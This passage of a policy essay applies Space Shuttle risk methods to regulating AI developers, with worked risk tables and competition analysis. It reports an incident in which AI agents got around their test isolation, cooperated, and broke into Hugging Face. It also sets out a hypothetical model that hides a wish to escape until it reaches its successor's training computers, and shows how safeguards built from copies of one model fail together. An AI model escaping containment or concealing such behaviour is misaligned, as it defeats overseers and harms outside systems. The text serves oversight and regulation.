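| Step | Possible answer for the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Agents pursuing a test result got around their isolation and cooperated |
| Failure of concern | Agents gain lasting control of computers outside the company |
| Likelihood of that failure | Uncertain, but the agents did break into an outside company |
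| Likelihood of catastrophe if it happens | Uncertain; depends on what the agents can do and how quickly people can stop them |
| Where else the mechanism could operate | Training runs, research agents inside the company, customers' systems, more capable models |

The trials produced two rules that would suit AI. Analysts needed at least two types of evidence to rate an outcome unlikely, and they could not cite past operation as evidence that something would not happen. Maggio and colleagues thought that citing past operation this way would lead people to accept abnormal behaviour as normal. Under the second rule, an AI developer could not argue that a break-in was harmless just because no catastrophe followed.

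An incident can also give analysts reason to revisit a scenario they had dismissed. In one trial, an anomaly led the team to recommend reconsidering a failure that analysts had left out of the Shuttle's risk assessment because they thought it improbable. Likewise, if a developer had estimated a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the incident would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low.

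The incidents cannot provide a reliable probability of catastrophe. Suppose two such break-ins happen a year, 1 in 20 leads to lasting control of outside computers, and 1 in 50 of those cases ends in catastrophe. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 500. If instead 1 in 5,000 of those cases ends in catastrophe, the yearly risk is 1 in 50,000. The incidents give some evidence of how often break-ins happen, but very little evidence of how often break-ins lead to lasting control or how often lasting control ends in catastrophe.

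Even the number of AI incidents is uncertain. The Shuttle's mission staff documented 125 anomalies over four flights, and analysts could consult the engineers who dealt with them. AI companies may not notice their own incidents promptly. OpenAI determined on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A count of public incidents could therefore rise because companies got better at finding them, or fall because companies stopped looking for them.

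Maggio and colleagues found that without access to the mechanism behind an incident, any conclusion about where else the fault might appear would be almost entirely speculative. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Both points support giving evaluators access to training and internal use.

The launch regulations go further and require an operator to address any flight anomaly relevant to public safety, as far as safety requires, before the next flight. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from starting another training run of the same kind until it had dealt with the cause of an incident like this one.

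### Practicability under competition

The duty to be as safe as reasonably practicable (ASARP) looks like the easiest part of the scheme to transfer to AI because it does not depend on any estimate of absolute risk. If a developer can isolate its test agents properly at small cost, it should do so whether the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Regulators could impose this duty now, while they argue about thresholds.

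Everett, Dezfuli and Youngblood treat what is practicable as a matter of judgement, and competition could distort that judgement. Suppose two developers are three weeks apart and better monitoring would take each of them six weeks to install. If only the leader installs it, the leader ends up three weeks behind. If only the follower installs it, the follower ends up nine weeks behind. Either could call this a disproportionate sacrifice. If both install it, the gap between them stays at three weeks, and the benefits of their models arrive six weeks later.

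The same safeguard can therefore be impracticable for each company and practicable for the industry. A regulator that applied ASARP to AI should ask how burdensome a measure would be if every developer adopted it. This does not fully answer the objection, because developers in other countries might not adopt the measure, and the regulator would have to decide how much weight to give their progress. But evaluators could compare the expected delay with the current lead to check a claim that a safeguard would let a foreign rival take the lead.

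Developers also cannot easily use the enormous value of AI to excuse weak safeguards, because under Everett's formula, the more a developer says its project is worth, the more it should spend on safety. Suppose a developer values its project at $1 trillion and expects to spend $100 billion on it. A $90 billion safeguard would reduce the surplus of value over cost by a tenth, so the developer should adopt it if it removes more than a tenth of the risk.

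### A worked example

Suppose a regulator limits the risk of catastrophe from one developer's whole operation to 1 in 1,000 a year. It chooses a margin ratio, k, of 3 because it expects UU risk to be three times the calculated risk, so the calculated risk can be at most 1 in 4,000 a year. The limit and all the estimates below are invented.

| Scenario | First estimate (per year) | After an incident | After better containment |
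|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a model to make a biological weapon | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Someone uses a model for a catastrophic cyberattack | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Agents escape human control | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Total calculated risk** | **About 1 in 4,300** | **About 1 in 2,900** | **1 in 4,000** |
| **Total with UU risk at k = 3** | **About 1 in 1,090** | **About 1 in 710** | **1 in 1,000** |

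The developer meets the limit at first. After an incident, analysts raise their estimate for loss of control, which pushes the total over the limit even though the model has not changed. Better containment halves the new estimate and brings the total back just within the limit. With k = 4, the limit on calculated risk would be 1 in 5,000, and the developer would have exceeded it at every stage.

A limit for each developer may still allow too much risk in total. If five developers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years would be about 9.5 per cent. The regulator could instead limit the whole industry's risk to 1 in 1,000 a year and give each developer a share.

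A regulator would take far too long to confirm from a record of safe operation that a developer met its limit. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is no more than 1 in 1,000 a year, it would need about 3,000 independent system-years without a catastrophe. One developer would take about 3,000 years to accumulate them, and five would take about 600, even if their systems were similar enough to count together and never changed.

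The limit applies to a developer's whole operation, so a million copies of a model running for a year make up one system-year, just as a spacecraft with a million parts makes one flight. The developer could not count that year as a million years of experience. If the regulator counted each copy as a separate system, a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would allow the million copies to cause about 1,000 catastrophes a year.

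The copies are not independent either, because they share the same trained parameters, so a hidden fault in one is present in all of them. Suppose a model would try to escape human control only if it gained access to the computers that train its successor. A million copies could answer customers' questions for years without revealing this, because none of them would have that access. Copies can also act together, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, and an attacker who finds a way past one copy's safeguards can use it against the others.

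Running many copies of a model helps developers find faults that occur at random, such as a rare input that makes the model give dangerous advice. Developers can also test individual safeguards enough times to estimate how often they fail. If skilled attackers fail to get past a safeguard in 299 independent attempts, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such attempts would succeed, provided that real attackers are no better than the testers.

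Two safeguards that each stop all but 1 in 100 attempts would together stop all but 1 in 10,000 if they failed independently. If both rely on copies of the same model, the same trick may defeat both, and close to 1 in 100 attempts could get through.
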